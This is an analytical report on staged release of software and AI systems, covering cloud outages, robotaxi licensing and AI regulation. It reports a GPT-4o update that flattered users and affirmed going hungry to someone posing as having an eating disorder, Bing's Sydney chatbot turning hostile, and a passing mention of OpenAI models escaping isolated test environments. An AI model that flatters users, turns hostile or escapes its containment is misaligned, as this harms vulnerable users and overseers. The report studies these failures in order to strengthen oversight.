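CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that none of this applied to Rapid Response Content, the configuration files Falcon uses to detect new kinds of suspicious behaviour. A hospital that deliberately stayed one version behind could still get a new file at the same time as everyone else.

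On 19 July, one of these files crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Apple's phased updates also start with 1% of users, but Apple picks them at random. CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depended on, so the percentage alone was a poor measure of how many people the update could harm.

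CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template for detecting attacks that had 21 fields, although Falcon supplied values for only 20. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard there, as did the four sets of detection rules it released in March and April. In July, a new set required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

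CrowdStrike cites the four earlier successful releases, which went to a large number of customers, as one of its reasons for trusting the new file. Those releases provided no evidence about the 21st field. A program that checks files before release also approved the file, because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Passing a check adds very little evidence of safety when the check relies on the developer's mistaken assumption.

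CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values, and it added a check to stop Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also releases new files in stages, starting with a canary group, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. The company hired two outside firms to review its code and commissioned an independent review of its whole process from development to release.

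### Code that never ran during its rollout

Two weeks before its outage of 12 June 2025, Google added a new check to Service Control, the system that decides whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within each customer's quota. It released the code region by region. But according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the part that later failed and caused the outage never ran during this rollout, because only a policy change could trigger it.

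An automated quota update with blank fields triggered the outage. Google's systems copied the update around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region because the new code could not handle the blanks. Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Calendar and other office tools. The region-by-region rollout had shown no problems for two weeks because the new code had been inactive.

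Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a page from a customer whose online checkout was disrupted, reproduces the full report. Google believes that a feature flag would have exposed the fault, because Google would have turned on the new check for internal projects first and then for one region at a time. That seems right only if the faulty policy had arrived while the check was still limited to a few projects, since the flag would not have limited the damage once the check was on everywhere. Engineers also needed to test the new code on a policy with blank fields during the first stage.

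Google had released the code with an emergency off switch, and engineers had used it in every region within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. Developers who roll back thousands of agents face a similar risk if all the agents reconnect to a shared service at once.

Google promised to keep changes to critical programs switched off by default and to spread globally shared data in steps. It also promised to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks fails. The outage had taken down Google's public status page, which delayed the first announcement by about an hour, so Google said it would make that system more independent.

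An AI developer can easily repeat the mistake with a feature that people seldom use. Suppose an update adds a payment tool to an agent, and 1,000 users complete 20,000 tasks without trouble but make only two payments. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the payment failure rate is below about 78%. Before expanding the release, the developer should have testers make many more payments between dummy accounts, including some with missing or nonsensical details.

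### A few minutes would have been enough

Security companies have a good reason to send some updates quickly, since attackers may already be using the methods an update is meant to stop. But these faults appeared so fast that even a very short stage could have caught them.

| Outage | How soon the fault appeared | Time to withdraw or disable the change | Slowest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | At the next Windows event of the relevant type | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors back online after ten days |
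| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An automated test failed 3 minutes after the first errors | About 3 hours | More than 5½ hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Staff declared an incident within 3 minutes | About 25 minutes | About 25 minutes |

Suppose Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1% of its servers and waited five minutes before sending it to the rest. The November file would have disrupted a hundredth of the traffic for a few minutes instead of most of it for up to three hours. Customers would have waited five minutes longer for protection against new bots, but that would be a good trade even if an attacker occasionally took advantage of the delay.

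CrowdStrike's customers took much longer to recover because withdrawing the file did not restart computers that had already crashed. Microsoft had to publish instructions and scripts for repairing them manually. Developers of agents that run on people's own machines should assume that a bad update will leave some of them unreachable.

A developer can find updates that skip the stages by listing every route by which a change can reach users and estimating how many people would have a faulty version after one minute. Any route that would reach everyone in that time needs a gate. For an AI product, the list should cover every component, including easily forgotten ones such as tool descriptions and emergency switches.

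A five-minute stage would still miss some bad updates. People notice immediately when a computer won't start, but it can take them days to notice that a chatbot has become too eager to please.

### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one case that Bloomberg reported, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

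OpenAI had put the update through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

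The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' vague unease, and it decided to launch.

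The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollout had finished before the first users' reactions made the problem clear, so spreading it over two days gave people very little protection.

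OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Developers who test changes separately still have to test them together before release.

One of the new training signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The A/B test also used these ratings, along with people's preferences and usage. People often like agreeable answers, so training on the ratings could increase flattery, and an overly flattering update would probably have done well in the test too. The favourable result was therefore weak evidence that the update was good.

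Suppose, as an invented example, that one update in ten is too flattering, and that the A/B test favours 90% of the flattering updates and 80% of the good ones. A favourable result raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to about 11%. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the good ones. If they feel uneasy about this update, and their judgment is independent of the A/B result, the chance rises to about 43%. A vague complaint from a few expert testers can therefore be much more useful evidence than a favourable A/B test on thousands of users.

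The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If testers feel uneasy about most new versions, the company can learn very little from their unease, and OpenAI has not published how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. But OpenAI could have delayed the full release without abandoning the update, by keeping the A/B group small for another week while researchers worked out what was bothering the testers.

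OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to invite some users to try certain updates early and give feedback. These volunteers could describe problems that rating buttons miss, but people who like trying new models may not be the ones most at risk from a model that flatters them.

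### The complaint from November 2022

In February 2023, Microsoft began a preview of a chatbot-assisted version of its search engine, Bing. More than a million people signed up within 48 hours, according to AI News. Microsoft let in only some of them at first. Within days, users were reporting strange and hostile conversations. In the best known, the chatbot called itself Sydney and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him.

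A user in India had described very similar behaviour more than two months earlier. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen. Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing and that the company had been testing earlier models in India since late 2020. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

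Like Gupta, another user quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* complained about the bot and thought it should be "removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for the search service, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

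A large company cannot investigate every forum post, but hostility in a chatbot is unusual enough that even one credible example deserves a closer look. Two complaints do not show how common the behaviour was, but staff could have confirmed that the problem existed by searching other conversations for similar replies or trying to provoke them.

Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems would be impossible to discover in the lab. That may be true, and it is a good argument for a pilot. But if the complaints were authentic, users in the pilot in India had already reported the problem, and the people in charge of the next stage did not know.

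After the public reports, Microsoft limited how many interactions people could have with the chatbot, saying that very long conversations could confuse the model. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the earlier complaints had also described trouble after long conversations. If the team had followed up on those complaints, it might have set a limit before the preview began.

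A developer can test for this weakness before a pilot starts. Someone outside the team could submit a fake report of a serious problem through the users' reporting channel, then time how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the rollout. If the report ends up with a support worker who has never heard of the product, the pilot is not ready.

### Who can stop a launch?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and that the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

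A New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* says that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without the committee's approval. Both report that Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's board.

It is unclear whether this was the chatbot that Gupta used. Microsoft described its Indian trials as tests of "earlier models", and the other two accounts describe the model differently. But if the reports are accurate, the companies had a formal approval step that one of them could bypass. They could have made it harder to skip by having the release software block any model without a recorded approval.

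The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also advised Microsoft to slow down before the February preview, warning about the risks of launching too early. Microsoft reportedly went ahead despite being told that it might take time to reduce strange and inaccurate answers. OpenAI knew about the risks but apparently could not delay its partner's product.

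A single company can also separate the people who see the evidence from the people who can act on it. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but other people decided to launch. In July 2026, OpenAI staff who could stop the company's cyber tests did not understand what the agents were doing. Companies can reduce this problem by letting the people who see the evidence pause a release.

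A tester who can block an update forever may be too cautious, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to take that power away. The power to pause an update temporarily is easier to defend. For example, any expert tester could be allowed to delay an update for a week, during which somebody has to either test the suspected problem or write down why the launch should proceed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so pausing every one for a week would have added only five weeks of delay in total.

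The people who can pause a release also need a fast way to undo it. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the flattery before the full rollback was complete, and Cloudflare's engineers needed to send an old file to every server at once. But a hurried repair can introduce a new fault, as happened in Cloudflare's December outage, when staff switched off a tool that was causing no harm. A sensible rule is to let staff skip the stages when restoring a version that worked before, but require them to stage anything new, however small, unless waiting would clearly do more harm.

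## What has step-by-step licensing of driverless cars shown?

Driverless-car companies in California need the state's permission to move to the next stage of a rollout, which OpenAI and Microsoft did not need for their chatbots. California has licensed these cars in stages since 2014, so it has one of the longest records of a public authority staging the rollout of an AI system.

### Three permits and a second regulator

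California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in a fixed order:

1. Testing with a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who can take over.
2. Testing without a safety driver.
3. Deployment, which opens the cars to the public.

California rules adopted in April 2026 require a company to drive 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases, or 500,000 for heavy trucks (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

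Permits also limit where and when the cars may drive. In October 2018, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, got California's first permit to test with nobody at the wheel. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), it could drive day and night within a mapped area, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour. Cruise, a General Motors company, began its public service under much tighter limits. Its cars could drive only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour.

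A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The commission requires a DMV deployment permit and a plan for keeping riders safe, according to its *Draft Resolution TL-19144*. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's operating area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California. Waymo then had to ask the commission to approve an updated safety plan, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows.

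A permit sets only the maximum public exposure, and a company can expand more slowly than it allows. The commission approved paid freeway rides around the start of March 2024 (Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways*, 2024), but Waymo didn't offer them until November 2025, and then to selected riders first (FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

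The stage with a safety driver has not always been the safest. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that three months later, a Waymo driver fell asleep, accidentally turned off the software and crashed. Like people who approve an AI agent's every action, safety drivers find it hard to stay alert when the machine is usually right.

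### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the statistical rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

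California's required 50,000 miles are a tiny fraction of that distance. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, so a car that crashed ten times as often would average two in 50,000 miles and have about a 13% chance of finishing without a crash. The requirement can reveal a very bad driver, but evidence about deaths has to come from public use.

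Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its recent pace it would have passed 275 million in July. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after being hit by another car, according to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The human average includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

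The calculation also assumes that the same system drove every mile. Waymo has changed its software and cars many times, so its total combines the records of many versions, some no longer in use. No company could finish the test if each new version had to start from zero, but counting old miles in full can make a bad update look safe because earlier versions were.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

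In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve the number of cars it was running.

On 2 October, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her, then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over to clear the lane. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

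Pulling over after a crash is normally a safety measure. Cruise's engineers had presumably tested it many times, but seldom, if ever, with a person under the car. Like Cloudflare's emergency switch, it was a familiar safeguard that did harm in an untested situation.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff had wanted officials to see the dragging in the video for themselves, so they did not point it out.

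On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger to the public and the misleading account. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the order in effect returned it to the first stage. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. Meanwhile, other Cruise cars kept carrying passengers with software that could make the same mistake. A full account on 3 October would have let the DMV act much sooner, which is a strong reason to punish incomplete reports even when the company was not entirely at fault for the accident.

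It is harder to say whether expansion made Cruise's cars more dangerous. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024 that people might normally have reported to the police. Of these, 38 happened in 2023, but Cruise also drove far more that year, and the researchers had no mileage figures to calculate a rate.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

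Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. The company takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It takes human crashes from police records in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the roughly 32% that people never report.

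Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They then compared the result with police records.

| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | About 85% to 99% |
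| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | About 79% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any that a person might report | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |

The intervals for Waymo can be calculated from its crash counts if the human crash rates are treated as exact. Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected.

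Those intervals account only for chance, and the choice of human comparison adds more uncertainty. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human crash rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries explains part of the gap, and its focus on busier streets probably explains much of the rest. Even with the lower rate, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes in the city, so the benefit seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

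Many driverless cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but the part of the reduction due to empty cars does not show that the software drives better.

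Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features. Insurance data partly address this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

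The evidence is more limited in newer cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on two crashes.

### Did the recalls follow expansion?

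Phil Koopman, a car-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures like Waymo's can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. Waymo's recalls show these failures more clearly. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software or limiting where it drives, rather than taking it to a garage.

| Recall | Cars | Problem | Possible link with expansion |
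|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | None obvious |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Many cases in Austin, a recent market |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | Incidents in San Antonio, a newer market |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway work zones | Freeway rides had begun in November 2025 |
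| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway rides had resumed in July |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | None obvious |

Waymo's experience with floods and freeways fits the idea that new settings reveal new faults. In San Antonio, floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek on 20 April 2026, 16 days after another had to be pulled from high water in the same city (WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026)). Years of driving in dry Phoenix could not have provided much evidence about how the cars would handle flooded roads.

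But a setting can be new even in a familiar city. Of the 13 freeway incidents behind the June recall, six were in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Both cities were among Waymo's oldest markets, and only the type of road was new. Barriers and police signals are common everywhere, so the faults involving them may have come to light mainly because more cars were driving more miles.

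Waymo's growth does not seem to have made ordinary crashes more frequent per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles has been falling. A larger fleet can still create new kinds of trouble. When a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo's cars in December 2025, they could obstruct far more traffic than a small fleet could have.

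### A repair that did not hold

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because of the work zones, changed its software and resumed in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times from 1 October to 6 November. On 5 November, three of them drove into the same closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

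The DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo says none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the DMV would have had no reason to act if it had relied on injury statistics. It treated near misses as evidence, which is sensible when the next car to enter a closed lane could hit a road worker.

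The gate in July was evidently too weak. A fleet's overall safety record is very weak evidence of whether its cars will recognise a row of cones, so a repaired function needs its own test. If Waymo's cars correctly handled ten staged lane closures, their failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 300 varied closures without a mistake, the rate would probably be below 1%, at least for closures like those in the test.

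The freeway ban also shows the value of a partial rollback. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Suspending all of them would have left many riders worse off and, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets, might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Officials who can only choose between a full suspension and a warning may wait too long to act.

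### The rules in 2026

California's April 2026 rules explicitly let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather. Local emergency officials can also declare temporary areas that driverless cars must avoid, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to CDLLife. The rules also require stronger safety cases, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

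Federal reporting requirements have become narrower. Since 2021, NHTSA had required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. In June 2025, it introduced damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. That makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but minor incidents that give early warning of a fault could go unreported.

NHTSA still does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Without mileage data, officials can count a company's crashes but cannot tell whether its cars are getting safer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

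### What would work for software agents?

A driverless car's permitted area resembles an agent's list of approved websites, tools and accounts. In both cases, the limits should depend on the type of task as well as the location. An agent with a long record of drafting emails may have little experience sending payments, just as Waymo's cars had little experience on freeways in cities where they had long driven on other streets.

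Mandatory reporting could also carry over, if companies report how many tasks were attempted as well as how many failed, and include near misses. But officials would depend more on the company's honesty, because an agent's mistake may be visible only to one user and the developer, whereas other drivers can film a robotaxi on the hard shoulder. Officials would also have no equivalent of police crash records to show how often office workers send a confidential file to the wrong person.

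Revocable permits would work for agents that run on their developers' computers, but not for models whose weights are already public.

Software lacks the physical limits that cars have. A robotaxi can hurt only people near it, whereas an agent with access to a shared database can damage the records of customers on several continents. Fleets also grow slowly, because somebody has to build each car. Waymo took four years to go from 74,000 driverless miles a year in Phoenix to 20.9 million, while Anthropic took less than four months to extend its browser agent from 1,000 subscribers to every paid plan. An agent could gain millions of users in 22 days, the time between Cruise's crash and its suspension. A permit for an agent would need to cap the number of users or actions in advance, because officials may not have time to react once something goes wrong.

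## What can governments require before wider AI release?

California specifies which permits a driverless-car company needs at each stage and how many test miles it must complete before the next one. Governments have several ways to hold back other AI systems or supervise their early use, but most don't specify what evidence would justify the next stage.

### Europe's supervised trials

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Companies will eventually have to show that these systems meet legal requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, before selling them.

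The Act gives companies two ways to try out a system beforehand. In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system under an agreed plan. This is a legal arrangement, unlike the isolated computing environments from which OpenAI's models escaped. In real-world testing under Article 60, the company runs the trial itself with an authority's approval.

The main terms appear in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*:

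| | Regulatory sandbox | Real-world testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Companies developing innovative AI systems | Companies developing high-risk systems |
| Approval | The authority and the company agree on a plan | The authority approves a plan; 30 days without a reply also counts as approval, unless national law rules that out |
| Time limit | Whatever the plan allows | Six months, plus six more if the company gives notice and explains why |
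| Number of people | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Harm to others | The company is liable, but faces no fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | The company is liable |

Article 60 protects the people in a trial mainly by requiring that somebody can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company also needs their informed consent, except in some police trials. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, people must give consent freely, after getting clear information about the trial's aims and possible inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data.

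A requirement that an AI system's actions be reversible works well for a program that ranks job applicants, as long as the employer reviews the ranking before filling the job. It is harder to meet for an agent that sends emails or payments. A developer could meet it by having a person approve each action, but the trial would then show very little about how the agent behaves without approval.

Requiring consent can also make a trial less informative. Job applicants who distrust the software may refuse to take part, and they may be the people who fare worst under it. Others may agree because they fear that refusing will hurt their chances, even though the Act forbids penalising anyone who withdraws.

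The time limits are clear, but the limits on scale depend on the authority. In a country that accepts silence as approval, a company could propose a trial with 100 job applicants or 100,000, and either could go ahead if the authority didn't reply within 30 days, perhaps because its staff were overworked. Under Article 60, the company can then extend the trial without fresh approval, whereas Manski's proposed drug licence would lapse by default.

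The rules for stopping a trial are stronger. The company must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the trial. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. In a sandbox, the authority can permanently suspend testing if the company cannot reduce a significant risk.

The Act does not specify which results would be good enough in either kind of trial. At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the results, which other officials must take "positively into account" when they assess the product. That could speed up approval. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so customers may never hear about a trial that went badly.

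The pass mark is supposed to apply later, when the company shows that its system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk products. Technical standards would make those requirements measurable, but they were late. That delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Each EU country originally had to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, as the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

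Meanwhile, the EU opened real-world testing to more products. Article 60 used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and now also covers medical devices and several other kinds of regulated product. A new Article 60a lets individual countries permit trials of a further group, including cars, aircraft and machinery. The new testing and sandbox provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

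The European Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-wide sandbox for systems built on their developer's own general-purpose model. These systems could include ChatGPT and Claude. Smaller companies would get priority. But the office does not have to create the sandbox, and developers would not have to use it. A general browser agent is not normally on the high-risk list, so a company like Anthropic can run a pilot without applying under Article 60.

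The new dates may discourage companies from using these trials. Until December 2027, a company can sell new hiring software without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software already on the market by then has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A supervised trial requires a company to wait for approval, collect consent and accept inspections. Unless other laws prevent it, a company could skip the trial and release the software before the December 2027 deadline.

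### Approving an update before it exists

Before a manufacturer builds an update to a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve the test that the update must pass. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

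The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its manufacturer wants to retrain it twice a year. The plan might allow the manufacturer to release a new version only if it catches at least 90% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than the original. The FDA and the manufacturer would agree on these requirements before anyone knew how the new version performed, so the manufacturer could not adjust them to fit the result. Anthropic published no such standard when it expanded its browser agent.

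Every version has to pass the same test, so small declines cannot build up over many updates. The test still has to be large enough to estimate a version's accuracy closely. A version that catches 184 of 200 strokes scores 92%, but its true rate could be as low as about 87%. If it catches 920 of 1,000, the score is the same, but the lower limit rises to just above 90%. A good plan would therefore specify the number of scans as well as the score.

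This tool sets the clearest condition for release of any discussed here, but it doesn't by itself limit how many patients an update reaches first. A manufacturer could send an update that passes its tests to every hospital at once unless the plan required smaller steps. The FDA also relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly, because it doesn't review each planned update before release.

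The method suits products with a narrow purpose. The manufacturer has to describe each change precisely enough to test it, and must apply again if the program will do a different job. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know what a new version can do until after training it. A plan built on the automated tests and user ratings that OpenAI relied on in April 2025 would probably have allowed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because neither measured flattery.

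### The June 2026 order

The United States has no comparable system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system.

Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

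The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, rather than directly before public release, and the order does not specify how long the trusted-partner stage should last. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still be within the framework.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a compulsory system would need this kind of government test, which makes the order more useful than its voluntary wording suggests. That is a fair point, but the test's threshold only determines which models enter the process. A compulsory system would also need a standard for when a covered model is ready for the public, such as how long its safeguards must withstand expert attackers, and the order contains none. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so a model dangerous mainly in biology might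 never enter the process.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

### How the government intervened

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | OpenAI is already showing the model to officials |
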